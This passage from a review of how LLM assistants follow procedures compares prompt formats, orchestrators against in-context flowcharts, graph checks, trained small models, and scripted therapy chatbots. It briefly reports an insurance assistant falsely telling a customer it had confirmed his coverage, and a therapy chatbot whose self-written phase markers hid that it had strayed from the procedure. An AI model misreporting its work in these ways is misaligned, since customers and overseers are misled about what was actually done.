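The loss in retail is larger than the two gains combined. According to Kang and colleagues, 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy concern the order of steps, but under 4% of those in retail do. A graph may be a poor way to present rules that mostly have no fixed order, like the shop's "never argue". This can't be the whole explanation, because the airline policy has almost as few ordered requirements and the graph did no harm there. Even in telecom, the gain came only from tasks where the model had to refuse something. The model solved just one of the 19 tasks that required it to carry out a permitted change, with or without the graph.

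Kang and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 with FlowAgent's language and controllers on the 40 telecom tasks. The model solved 14, four more than with the ordinary prompt, but far fewer than were solved when a separate program tracked the current step.

An earlier experiment on telephone support also had mixed results. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) rewrote a support policy as a more detailed workflow, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did slightly better with it. But when the prompt already listed the exact actions that would solve the problem, both models did worse with the workflow. The researchers suspect that the extra guidance confused the models. Since the rewrite added detail as well as structure, the improvement may not be due to the format.

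Format may affect stronger models less. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models by having them build the same small program from five equivalent descriptions, including prose and a version with Mermaid diagrams. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores across the five formats was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.42 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pattern is less clear than the paper suggests, because the gap was slightly larger for GPT-5 (0.92) than for the smaller GPT-5-mini (0.83), and each model tried each format only three times. Sonnet scored about the same with prose and Mermaid, but it processed 2.4 times as much text with Mermaid, which would make Mermaid more expensive.

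Strong models may still be sensitive to format when the prompt is very long. Eliav also tested how well models find facts in long documents. At 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), one model's accuracy varied by 48 percentage points between formats. No format was reliably best, and a format that suited one model could be the worst for another. Most single procedures are far shorter than 128,000 tokens, but a company that puts all its procedures in one prompt could come closer to that length.

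There is less evidence on predictability. Xiao and colleagues ran their tests three times but reported only the averages. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports significantly higher stability on coding tasks with JSON and with YAML, another notation for structured data, than with its baseline prompts. Its stability measure is based on overlap in wording between texts, so a high score doesn't mean the results are correct.

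The shop owner could edit a flowchart and have software convert it to whatever format the model reads, much as Xue and colleagues convert workflows between JSON and code. The owner could try several formats on the same test conversations and keep the one that works best. Repeating the test after switching to a new model would be sensible, since Canedo found that the best format differed between Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

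## The same flowchart run by a program or placed in the prompt

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to keep track of the current step. An orchestrator is a program that does this for the model, which should reduce the risk of losing track. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same flowcharts with an orchestrator and with the whole flowchart in its prompt. It failed in 100 of 600 conversations with the orchestrator and in 34 without it.

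The orchestrator used LangGraph, a widely used software framework in which developers define an assistant as a graph of steps. The three flowcharts covered travel booking (14 steps), Zoom technical support (14 steps) and insurance claims (55 steps). Claude also played the customers, who had preferences and personalities but knew nothing about the flowchart. Each design handled 200 conversations per domain.

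### One turn in each design

One simulated customer wants to spend nine days in Spain with three friends and has a budget of €2,600. After the greeting, the conversation reaches a step called ASSESS. The assistant needs a destination, dates or a timeframe, the number of travellers and a budget before it presents any options. The step has four exits, for missing information, unclear information, complete information and a customer who gives up.

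With the orchestrator, this turn takes two requests to the model:

1. The program looks up the stored step, adds the ASSESS instructions to the system prompt and requests a reply. Claude might ask when the friends want to travel.
2. In a routing call, the program sends Claude the conversation and the four conditions. Claude picks one, presumably "missing_info", and the program stores the step that this arrow leads to.

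In-context execution uses only one request. The system prompt contains all 14 steps as numbered text, with lines such as "If 'missing_info': Go to Step 4". Claude works out from the conversation that it has reached ASSESS, then asks about the dates. It doesn't record which branch it took, so it has to work out its position again on the next turn.

Working out its position afresh each time can also help a model, because it gets a new chance to be right, much like the chance of recovery in Wang and colleagues' model of long tasks. In the orchestrated design, the reply and the branch come from separate requests, which may disagree. Claude could ask for the dates, and the routing call could then accept "nine days" as a timeframe and classify the information as complete. The program would store that mistake and base the next instructions on it.

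### Failures, requests and costs

| Domain | Design | Failed conversations | Requests to the model | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Orchestrator | 24% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Travel | In context | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
| Zoom | Orchestrator | 9% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Zoom | In context | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Insurance | Orchestrator | 17% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |
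| Insurance | In context | 5% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |

The last three columns are averages per conversation. A conversation counts as failed if an LLM judge, again Claude, gave it 3 or less out of 5 for task success. A score of 3 means the assistant got through the middle of the procedure but the conversation then trailed off, so a failed conversation can still be a partial success.

The orchestrator makes more requests because of the routing calls, but it uses fewer tokens because it sends only one step's instructions at a time. In-context execution sends the whole insurance flowchart, about 4,000 tokens, with each of about ten requests, which accounts for roughly 40,000 of the 68,000 tokens. The extra cost per failure avoided is about 20 to 40 cents, which most companies would be willing to pay.

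The in-context cost may be somewhat higher. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, a companion paper by Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), puts it at $0.133 for travel and $0.103 for Zoom, without explaining the difference. It also reports that an average insurance conversation took 121 seconds with the orchestrator and 53 seconds without it, partly because the orchestrated conversations had more turns.

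### What a different judge changed

Claude scored each conversation on five qualities, which gave 15 comparisons across the three domains. In-context execution scored higher in all of them. But models tend to give higher scores to text like their own, and a judge from the same family might favour replies that Claude wrote with fewer constraints. Dennis and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. In-context execution scored significantly higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the orchestrator did not score higher in any.

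When GPT-4.1 scored the conversations, the advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained in every domain, but the advantage in naturalness almost disappeared. GPT-4.1 gave both designs about 4 for naturalness. Claude had given the in-context conversations an average of 5.00 in each of the three domains, although its instructions said that a 5 should be rare.

The published failure rates are based only on Claude's scores, and at least the travel rates would be lower if GPT-4.1's scores were used. GPT-4.1 gave the orchestrated travel conversations an average of 4.69 out of 5 for task success. Every failure scores at least two points below perfect, so at most about 16% of these conversations can have failed by GPT-4.1's scores, compared with 24% by Claude's. For in-context execution, the limit is about 6%, compared with 11.5%. The ranking of the two designs is therefore more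 trustworthy than the failure rates.

### Why the orchestrator did worse

Dennis and colleagues blame the failures on misrouting, conflicting branch conditions and lost context. They base this on reading transcripts and don't report how many failures had each cause.

Misrouting could plausibly explain much of the gap. If the assistant and customer took turns, the numbers of requests imply an average of about two routing calls per conversation in travel, one and a half in Zoom and three and a half in insurance. If every wrong routing call ruined the conversation and everything else went as well as with in-context execution, a routing error rate of only 4% to 7% would produce the extra failures, though nobody measured the actual rate.

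The customer going to Spain shows how conditions can conflict. The dates are missing, and it's unclear whether €2,600 is for each person or the whole group, so two of the four conditions at ASSESS hold when exactly one should. This is a fault in the flowchart, but it causes less trouble when the chart is in the prompt. A program has to take one arrow, while a model that reads the whole chart can ask both questions in one message.

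It is harder to tell what context the orchestrated model lost. The instructions for ASSESS refer to "the conversation so far", so the model could presumably read the customer's earlier answers, but it didn't have the rest of the flowchart. In one insurance case, a man who had hit a deer described the accident and the damage. The program then moved to a step about coverage, where the assistant asked for some of the same details again. The conversation became repetitive and never reached a settlement. A model that can see the later steps may more easily recognise that a step is already finished.

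Two of the published transcripts don't show what caused the failures. In the Spanish case, the paper says that the orchestrated assistant lost the information that the budget was per person. But the simulated customer had just called it "€2600 total for 4 people" and only then contradicted this. In a Zoom case, both assistants suggested checking the microphone permission. The in-context assistant's customer found it switched off, which solved the problem, while the orchestrated assistant's customer replied that it was already on. Chance differences between customers should even out over 200 conversations, so the totals are still informative.

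One result in the companion paper is hard to reconcile with the claim that the failures are inherent to orchestration. Dennis and colleagues also ran the travel flowchart under a different orchestrator with Qwen 2.5 3B, a model they describe as roughly 70 times smaller than Claude. According to the same judge, it failed in only 4.5% of conversations. It averaged a lower task-success score than Claude with LangGraph (3.93 against 4.17), so it seems to have brought nearly every conversation to an acceptable end without handling many of them well. Still, the small model's low failure rate suggests that some of LangGraph's 24% probably comes from how the researchers wrote this version. In the ASSESS instructions, for example, they tell the model to present travel options once it has all the information, although the flowchart has a separate step for presenting them.

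### The winning prompt still contains a flowchart

The prompt that won contains the whole flowchart, with numbered steps, branch conditions and instructions to go from one step to another, much like the text that Low-code LLM sends to its executing model. The paper's title could suggest that an ordinary prompt is enough, but the researchers didn't test a version in prose. Their result is evidence against having a program enforce the flowchart, at least in the way they did it, but it doesn't show whether a flowchart works better than a free-form prompt. Comparisons of formats that do address that question had mixed results.

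The experiment also changed two things at once, because the orchestrator both tracked the current step and hid the other steps from the model. A program could track the step while the model reads the whole chart, as in FlowAgent. *StateM* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The agent and its human supervisor can both read and edit the states, the conditions for moving between them and the history, while software enforces the moves. Adding such a version to the experiment would have shown whether the harm came from the program's control or from hiding the other steps.

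The experiment didn't measure controllability as defined here, because nobody edited a flowchart during it. The researchers also didn't repeat the same scenario to see how much the outcome varied. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an owner's change from 30 days to 14 would work reliably in either design.

### Steps that must never be skipped

The experiment also didn't test whether the assistant followed the flowchart step by step. The scoring instructions printed in the paper don't include the flowchart. They cover whether the assistant moved through the stages and reached a clear end. If the shop's assistant paid a refund without checking the delivery date, the conversation might well score 5, because it would be short and pleasant and end clearly with a happy customer.

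The assistants had no tools, so none of them could do real damage. The in-context insurance assistant told the man who hit the deer that it had confirmed his coverage, but it had no policy database to check. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestrators may still be useful when an assistant works with outside systems or runs on a weaker model. They also list the simulated customers, the invented procedures and the use of a single framework as limitations.

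Dennis and colleagues also used a fairly basic orchestrator. They describe no explicit verification gates or fixed rules for retrying, both of which the state machine in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) has. They therefore tested the drawbacks of external control without some of its main benefits.

There seems to be no direct replication or rebuttal yet, but Balaji and colleagues found the opposite in a related comparison. Their agent that received instructions step by step from a program followed the procedures consistently better than the one that received the whole procedure in one prompt. Their agents used tools, and their score drops to zero after one missed tool call. That favours a design that prevents missed steps, while Dennis and colleagues' scores favour one that keeps a conversation flowing.

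The strength of the model may also matter, since Balaji and colleagues' tests included the older GPT-4o. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, because a separate program also helped the newer GPT 5.4 on Kang and colleagues' telecom tasks.

A better test would give both designs real tools and check how each design used them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) shows how this could work by running an assistant on a resettable database of customer records. It then checks the dialogue, the route through the graph, the tool calls and the final state of the records together. In one example, the assistant refuses an invalid transfer without changing any record, then carries out the user's corrected request.

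Even a good test may be too small for a rule that must never be broken. If an assistant checks the date in all 200 test conversations, it could still be skipping the check up to 1.5% of the time (at the usual 95% confidence level). The shop would need about 3,000 conversations without a lapse to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. Preventing such lapses is the main attraction of scripted systems such as Salesforce's Agent Script.

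The shop may not need to script the whole conversation for this. It could put the flowchart in the prompt and have the payment software refuse any refund for an order delivered more than 30 days ago. The model would then handle the conversation, and ordinary code would check refunds, the one action that costs money. If the limit changed, the owner would have to remember to update both the flowchart and the payment software.

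### Finding faults before a customer does

A graph outside the model has another use, which doesn't depend on how well the model follows it. Software can search it for mistakes. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a program that extracts the workflow graph from LangGraph or one of three other frameworks and checks that:

- every end node can be reached from the start
- every reachable step leads to some end node
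- every step except an end node has an exit
- every arrow leaving a branching step has a condition
- the graph contains a step where a person reviews the work
- every step that uses a tool names the tool

When a check fails, the program usually prints a path that leads to the fault. In a sample email-sorting workflow, the developer forgot to connect a drafting step to the sending step, so the workflow would write drafts for ordinary emails but never send them. Someone who tested only urgent emails would not notice the missing connection.

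A stricter version of the fifth check tests whether a person reviews the work on every path to a sensitive action. The program deletes all the review steps and searches from the start. If it can still reach the action, some path avoids review. The same method works for any step that must not be skipped. In the shop's table, deleting step 2, which checks the delivery date, leaves no path to the refund in step 4. If the owner later adds an arrow from step 1 to step 3 for loyal customers, the search, still without step 2, reaches the refund through steps 1 and 3. This shows the owner that loyal customers can return items any time after delivery.

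These checks take about a tenth of a second for a graph with 5,000 steps. They found structural faults in five of 18 test workflows, but Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows and included the faults on purpose, so the figure doesn't show how common such faults are. The checks also miss a lot. The shop's table passes because step 1 has an exit, even though it has no branch for a customer without an order number. The ASSESS step would also pass, because the program checks that each arrow has a condition but not that only one condition can hold. In LangGraph, the program recognises a review step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss one called "manager approval".

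The program can also check rules about the order of steps, but these rules need careful wording. One sample rule is meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment. If a shop copied this rule for refunds, the assistant could issue a refund before getting approval.

The shop could run all these checks and then paste the flowchart into a prompt. The checks would still find faults in the chart, but the model could jump from step 1 to step 4 even if the chart has no such path. If an orchestrator permits only the moves in the chart, and the chart doesn't change during the conversation, the conversation can't follow a path that isn't in the chart.

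### Stopping endless loops

Some of the failed insurance conversations went round in circles, and an orchestrator can limit this. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes Graph Harness, a design in which each step has a time limit and a maximum number of retries. If a step fails, the program must first run it again, then change its settings, and may request a new plan only if neither works. A brief network fault therefore doesn't lead to a new plan.

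The time and retry limits cap how long a run can take. A step with a time limit of τ and b retries can run for at most τ(b + 1). If looking up an order may take 10 seconds and the program may retry twice, the assistant gives up after at most 30 seconds. The graph has a finite number of steps and no loops, so a run of any given plan must end. It may end in failure, and the shop would then need a colleague to take over.

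Wei proposes Graph Harness but reports no experiments with it. The ban on loops would also exclude the travel flowchart, which goes back from assessing the customer's information to gathering more. For a conversation, a simpler remedy would be to allow loops but count them, and call a colleague when the assistant reaches the same step for, say, the fourth time. In Wei's informal survey of existing projects, three of the four graph-based systems tended to get stuck in repeated attempts at recovery, which suggests that a graph alone isn't enough.

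Some graphs are also too large for a prompt, although the insurance flowchart took up only 2% of the text Claude could read at once. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for investigating faults in Microsoft's cloud databases. Its graph can contain tens of thousands of steps and connections, so software retrieves only the part that seems relevant. That part averages 3,900 tokens, about as much as the entire insurance flowchart. The model then chooses the next action from it, so the software controls the model more loosely than LangGraph's routing does.

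### A permitted move doesn't prove that the work was done

If the shop's orchestrator moves from step 2 to step 3, this shows only that a routing call chose the branch for orders delivered in the last 30 days. The model may have looked up the delivery date, guessed it, or relied on a customer's claim that the parcel came last week. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an orchestration program can ensure every move follows an arrow and still rely on the model's own report that it has finished the step.

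They suggest keeping two records of progress, one that the model writes and one that only the program can change. Before moving to the next step, the program checks for something the current step should have produced, such as a saved file. For the refund, this could be an entry in the order system's log showing that the assistant looked up this order number and what date the system returned. The program can then compare that date with today's.

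Some steps leave no such evidence in the log, such as being patient with an upset customer or understanding what the customer wants. Huang and colleagues also concede that their method can make a model open a document but can't make it draw the right conclusion.

If an LLM judge checks the steps that code can't check, its errors add up. Wei calls the difference between passing a check and being correct the "validation gap". If a judge that is right 95% of the time passes ten steps, the chance that all ten are correct may be as low as 60% (0.95¹⁰).

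### Training the flowchart into a small model

Training is the remaining way to make a model follow a flowchart. In the companion paper, Dennis and colleagues had Claude write thousands of conversations along different paths through each flowchart, then trained small models on them. Once trained, a model receives only a brief instruction, for example that it is a helpful travel booking assistant. The travel model had 3 billion parameters and the other two had 8 billion.

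| Design | Failed: travel | Failed: Zoom | Failed: insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with LangGraph | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Claude with the flowchart in its prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Small trained model | 5.5% | 11% | 9% |

By this measure, the trained models look competitive with Claude under LangGraph. But Claude wrote their training conversations and judged the results, so it may have scored them higher because they sound like it. GPT-4.1 gave Claude with LangGraph a higher average score for task success than it gave the trained model in all three domains. In insurance, Claude with LangGraph scored 4.64 and the trained model scored 4.16.

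The trained models cost a tenth of a cent or less per conversation, which is 128 to 462 times cheaper than in-context execution. However, these figures assume a busy server that handles many conversations at once. The processor in the calculation rents for $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, whether or not anyone is using it. That $60 would pay for about 580 travel conversations with the flowchart in Claude's prompt, so a small shop would probably save nothing.

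The bigger drawback is that every edit means training the model again on about 1,600 new conversations, which is far slower than editing a prompt. Dennis and colleagues estimate that each retraining takes 30 to 50 minutes with eight powerful processors, or three to four hours with one, and costs $50 to $80.

They propose testing each new version on 50 conversations. Even if all 50 went well, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%. They also don't report changing a rule and checking whether the retrained model had adopted it. The shop's owner couldn't read the refund period directly from the model and would have to run test conversations to find it out.

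## Therapists' dialogue scripts and a chatbot for physical activity

Dennis and colleagues trained their small models on conversations written by Claude. Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, instead used dialogue scripts written by human experts. To build a chatbot that encourages exercise, they gave these scripts to GPT-4o both as training material and as part of the prompt. With the script in its prompt, GPT-4o asked 96% of the experts' questions, and users found it more empathetic than a program that could only repeat the script. Without the script it asked 13%, but that version had a three-sentence prompt and had never seen the questions.

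### What the experts wrote

Fifteen research associates, each with at least a bachelor's degree in clinical or health psychology, wrote 1,876 utterances on 26 topics, such as bad weather, sleep and setting a goal. The scripts draw on motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back so that clients find their own reasons to change. They also draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, such as the belief that a short walk is worthless if there's no time for a long one.

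Each topic is a tree of questions, reflections and advice. As with Low-code LLM's résumé helper, an expert sets out a procedure for conversations between the model and somebody else, but these scripts are far more detailed. Here is one branch of the topic on confidence, shortened:

| Step | What the chatbot does | Answer on this branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask how confident the client is, from 0 to 10, of reaching tomorrow's step goal | 7 |
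| 2 | Remark that this is quite confident, and ask why it's a 7 and not a 5 | The client walks to school every day |
| 3 | Agree that this could help, and ask what would have to change for a 9 | The client doesn't know |
| 4 | Sympathise, and offer some tips | Yes |
| 5 | Advise splitting the goal into small pieces | – |

In step 2, the chatbot compares the client's 7 with a lower number, which makes the client think of reasons for confidence, whereas asking why the answer wasn't 10 would make them think of reasons for doubt. The tips in step 5 suit someone who has no ideas, so a client who already knows what would help needs a different branch.

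### Four chatbots and one set of scripts

In Study 1, 43 adults talked to four chatbots in varying order and rated each one right after the conversation. One was a rule-based program that classified the client's answer and sent the experts' next line. The other three used GPT-4o. The plain model's prompt assigned it the role of a psychotherapist using one of the two therapies and included the topic's name and definition. The fine-tuned model had the same short prompt, but Sun and colleagues had first trained it on the scripts. The last model's prompt contained all the dialogue flows for the topic and instructions for moving through them. Sun and colleagues call both fine-tuning on the full scripts and including them in the prompt "script-aligned generation".

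| Measure | Fixed rules | Plain model | Fine-tuned model | Script in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions asked | 98.81% | 12.62% | 70.24% | 96.42% |
| Topics brought to a natural end | 100% | 85.71% | 71.43% | 97.62% |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| Felt like motivational interviewing (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
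| Motivation to change (1–5) | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

Fine-tuning worked much less well than putting the script in the prompt. The fine-tuned model left out almost a third of the questions and finished fewer topics than the plain model. Sun and colleagues suspect that it struggled when participants asked about something outside the script. There may also have been too little training material. Dennis and colleagues trained their models on thousands of complete conversations, while these 26 topics together contain fewer than 2,000 utterances.

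### How the questions stayed while the wording changed

The prompt uses Tree of Thoughts, a technique in which a model considers several possible next steps before choosing one. It also specifies a breadth-first search, so the model compares all the options at one level of the tree before looking deeper. In a dialogue script, each level is roughly one turn of the conversation. When the client in the example doesn't know what would raise their confidence, the model looks only at the branches that leave step 3, chooses the one for clients without ideas, and offers tips in its own words. It can mention the walk to school, which the client brought up earlier, but it can't go straight to planning tomorrow's route, because no branch leads there from step 3.

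The script therefore limits the choice of branch to a few options, but the model is free to choose its words. Participants could also leave the script. One of them liked that the chatbot answered a specific question and then returned to where the conversation had left off.

It isn't clear what enforced the limit. Sun and colleagues say the model received only the valid next options at each turn, which would require a program to track the current step. But the prompt in their appendix contains every flow for the topic, with instructions for the model to find its own place, go level by level and ignore deeper branches until it has chosen a path. If that is the prompt they used, this was in-context execution, and GPT-4o kept to the tree by following the instructions. That would be a small task compared with the insurance flowchart, since a topic has 72 utterances on average.

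The study also does not show that the search instructions were necessary. A plain request to follow the same flows might have produced a similar figure, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no other prompting technique.

The 96.42% also measures only the share of scripted questions that the chatbot asked, not whether it took the right branch or gave suitable advice. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they recognised a question after the model had reworded it. A rewording such as "Why only a 7?" would look much like the question in step 2 but have the opposite effect on the client.

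Editing such a prompt could be awkward too. It lists the flows as pairs of utterances, so if two flows begin the same way, the shared questions presumably appear twice. An expert who rewords one would then have to change every copy. The study didn't test any edits.

### Fixed rules and empathy

The program with fixed rules asked nearly every question but came last for empathy, and the example branch suggests why. After the client mentions walking to school, the script replies that this could make the client more confident. The experts couldn't know what the client would say, so they wrote a reflection that fits almost any answer. One participant described the program as "more like a good lesson than a conversation and coaching", though others liked how clear and direct it was.

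All three versions of GPT-4o scored significantly higher for empathy than the fixed rules. The plain model scored 2.99 and the prompted script 3.07, a difference that was not significant. So the gain in empathy seems to come from letting a model write the replies, and following a script didn't noticeably reduce it. Sun and colleagues report in their abstract that the script-aligned models significantly outperformed the other chatbots in empathy, but their results support this only for the comparison with fixed rules. Even the best score is close to 3, the middle of the scale, so on average participants neither agreed nor disagreed that the chatbot understood them.

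The fixed rules covered 99% of the experts' questions and the plain model covered 13%, yet both scored 3.13 for motivational interviewing. Apparently, neither the right questions nor fluent, flexible language was enough on its own to make a conversation feel like motivational interviewing. The prompted script had both and scored 3.74, significantly higher than the other two.

These are first impressions from people who mostly had no training in therapy. Only seven of the 43 worked in health or medicine. The session lasted about 30 minutes, which left less than eight minutes for each conversation and its questionnaire.

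A longer trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, found the same gap between scripted and generated replies. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, gave 160 adults one of two versions for two weeks. Both led users through the same kinds of exercise, but in one a language model wrote some of the replies. When Woebot summed up a user's problem, users confirmed that it had understood them 98% of the time with the language model and 69% with fixed rules. However, users' satisfaction and their sense of a bond with Woebot were nearly the same in both groups.

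### Experts write the questions and the model chooses the moves

Writing 1,876 utterances takes a lot of work, and a new topic needs a new tree. In Study 2, Sun and colleagues tried a looser method, script-strategy aligned generation, that does without the tree. For each topic, experts supply a series of key questions and, if they wish, some general advice. Each reply then takes two requests:

1. The model reads the conversation and predicts which strategy should come next: a question, a reflection, advice or a combination.
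2. The model writes a reply that follows this strategy. It rephrases the experts' own text for questions and advice, and composes reflections freely.

Sun and colleagues draw the line there because they consider reflections less risky. A clumsy reflection may annoy a client, but bad health advice could do harm. In the example, if the client has no ideas, the model might predict a reflection followed by advice. It would then write its own sympathetic sentence and reword the experts' tip about small pieces.

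The prediction works much like a routing call. On two collections of counselling dialogues, GPT-4 predicted the recorded strategy 50% of the time in one and 34% in the other, where a single reply may combine several strategies. GPT-4o trained for the task reached 64% and 47%. Sun and colleagues find this accuracy acceptable because more than one strategy can be appropriate at a given moment. That's true, but the test then can't show whether a prediction that differs from the record is a good alternative or a poor choice.

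Other research supports the general idea of naming a strategy before replying. *Move by Move* (2026) sorts what therapists do into ten moves and reports that language models ask too many questions and explain too little compared with human therapists. Offering the models these moves as tools halved their average difference from the human pattern, without any training.

The 21 participants in Study 2 used an app for ten days. They all used the version with fixed rules for five days. For the other five, about half used a version with the full script in the prompt, and the rest used one with the looser method.

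| Rating (1–5) | Full script in the prompt | Key questions and predicted strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Engagement | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| Felt like motivational interviewing | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Bond and shared goals | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Usability | 4.04 | 4.09 |

None of these differences is significant, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform comparably. The averages are close, but with only about ten people in each group, a real difference of half a point in empathy would usually not reach significance. That is about the gap between fixed rules and the prompted script in Study 1. The full script scored significantly higher than the fixed rules on five of seven ratings, and the looser method did so on two.

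The looser method used 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, or 37.5% of the utterances in the full scripts, which is the basis for the claim that it needs less than 40% of the scripted content. Sun and colleagues didn't measure experts' hours, so they note that experts wouldn't necessarily save 60% of their time. Good questions may take longer to write than the reflections between them, but experts would no longer have to design the branches.

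The study doesn't report what share of the key questions the looser chatbot asked, which is a more serious gap. That share was the main evidence in Study 1 that a model was following the experts. Study 2 relies instead on the impressions of users, who can't notice a missing question because they have never seen the list. The printed prompt for the second request doesn't contain the experts' questions either, so it is unclear how the software selected the next one.

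Over five days, participants' motivation rose from 3.74 to an average of 4.07 with fixed rules, 4.13 with the full script and 4.14 with the looser method. Daily steps also increased with both versions of GPT-4o and fell with the fixed rules, but Sun and colleagues give no statistical test of these changes. In such small groups, a few rainy days or one participant's weekend hike could change the averages.

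*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Aimi, a newer chatbot for physical activity that combines planned replies with stricter control of the sequence. An orchestrator moves the conversation through four stages: engaging the client, finding a focus, drawing out reasons for change, and planning. One model request checks whether the client has reached the goals of the current stage, a second plans a reply, and a third writes it. If the client begins to doubt the goal during planning, the orchestrator goes back a stage.

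Eighteen people pretended to be inactive and talked to Aimi, to a scripted chatbot and to a human coach with basic training. An expert then coded the transcripts. Good motivational interviewing has a high ratio of reflections to questions, and the typical ratio was 0.84 for Aimi, 0.62 for the human coach and 0.25 for the scripted chatbot. As with Woebot, this barely affected users' opinions, and their ratings of the three did not differ significantly. Some thought Aimi reflected too much. The study didn't test the same model with a single prompt, so we can't tell from it whether the stages helped.

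### What a detailed prompt can do

Sun and colleagues conclude from Study 1 that expert-written dialogue is still essential. Their comparison shows, as expected, that a model given the experts' questions asks more of them than a model without them. The plain model wasn't given the questions, so its 12.62% measures how often it happened to produce the same ones, not how well it followed instructions. Testing whether the tree matters would require giving GPT-4o the same questions and conditions in ordinary paragraphs. FlowBench suggests that prose might do about as well over a whole conversation.

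Two other teams have tested GPT-4o in therapy with a long prompt, using the same version of the model as Sun and colleagues. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, rewrote an older chatbot's script as a detailed system prompt. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan activities that improve their mood. The prompt divides a session into seven phases, each with a goal, a test for when it is complete, and examples of good and bad dialogue. Another copy of GPT-4o played the patients in 48 sessions.

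The researchers report that the chatbot completed all seven phases every time. Ten clinicians, most of them still in training, gave its treatment an average score of 4.03 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. But in two sessions the chatbot strayed from the procedure. One simulated patient kept asking "What if that doesn't help?", and the chatbot answered each time without returning to the plan. These sessions could still count as complete because the researchers checked for phase markers that the model itself wrote. Huang and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in orchestrators that rely on a model's own report.

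The clinicians also noticed that the chatbot followed steps without much judgement. For example, it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea for that patient. A flowchart might not prevent this unless someone had anticipated naps and added a branch for them.

This long prompt sets out steps in a fixed order, so it is not really free-form. Kuhlmeier and colleagues chose a fixed order because the chatbot had followed the procedure less closely when it had more freedom. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow a simple workflow in its prompt without a tree of scripted replies, at least with cooperative patients. The clinicians rated the simulated patients as very easy to treat.

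Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, came closer to using ordinary prose. Their chatbot talks to smokers who are unsure about quitting, and its single prompt mostly describes how to conduct the conversation. Clinicians read test conversations and corrected the prompt until they were satisfied. For example, they added instructions for each problem when they found that the chatbot talked too much, brought up smoking too soon and made assumptions about how much the client smoked.

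An automated assessment found that 98% of the chatbot's utterances were consistent with motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counsellors. The 96.42% in Study 1 is the share of the experts' questions that the chatbot asked, so the two figures aren't comparable. A chatbot could score 98% for consistency with motivational interviewing without asking any of those questions. Which measure matters depends on whether a clinic wants conversations in a certain style or needs every client to answer the same questions.

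Ali and colleagues tested the chatbot on 106 real smokers. A week after one conversation, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase might have come from answering questions about smoking or from talking to any chatbot.

### Trials with and without a script

In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) made a comparison much like the one missing from Study 1. They randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to use one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. The therapy was a self-help method in which people imagine caring for their childhood selves. In the first chatbot, an orchestrator moved the conversation through 12 states. The second used the same prompts joined into one, and the third was given no information about the therapy.

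| Rating (1–5) | Orchestrator | Same prompts in one | No therapy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |

Only the difference in naturalness was significant, and it is too large to put down to chance even with seven ratings tested. It goes against the results of Dennis and colleagues, whose orchestrator never scored higher on naturalness. But in their experiment language models played the customers and gave the scores, whereas people gave the ratings here.

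The orchestrator may not be the only reason its version did better. That version also kept a long-term memory of what users had said and chose exercises to suit them, which the single prompt didn't do. Its messages were much shorter too, averaging about 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single prompt and 635 for the chatbot without instructions. People may have found short messages more natural. A designer can request short messages with a line in the prompt, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues set a limit of 30 words. Some of the orchestrator's rules would be harder to guarantee with a prompt. For example, it waits until the user has sent at least two messages about their feelings before it moves on.

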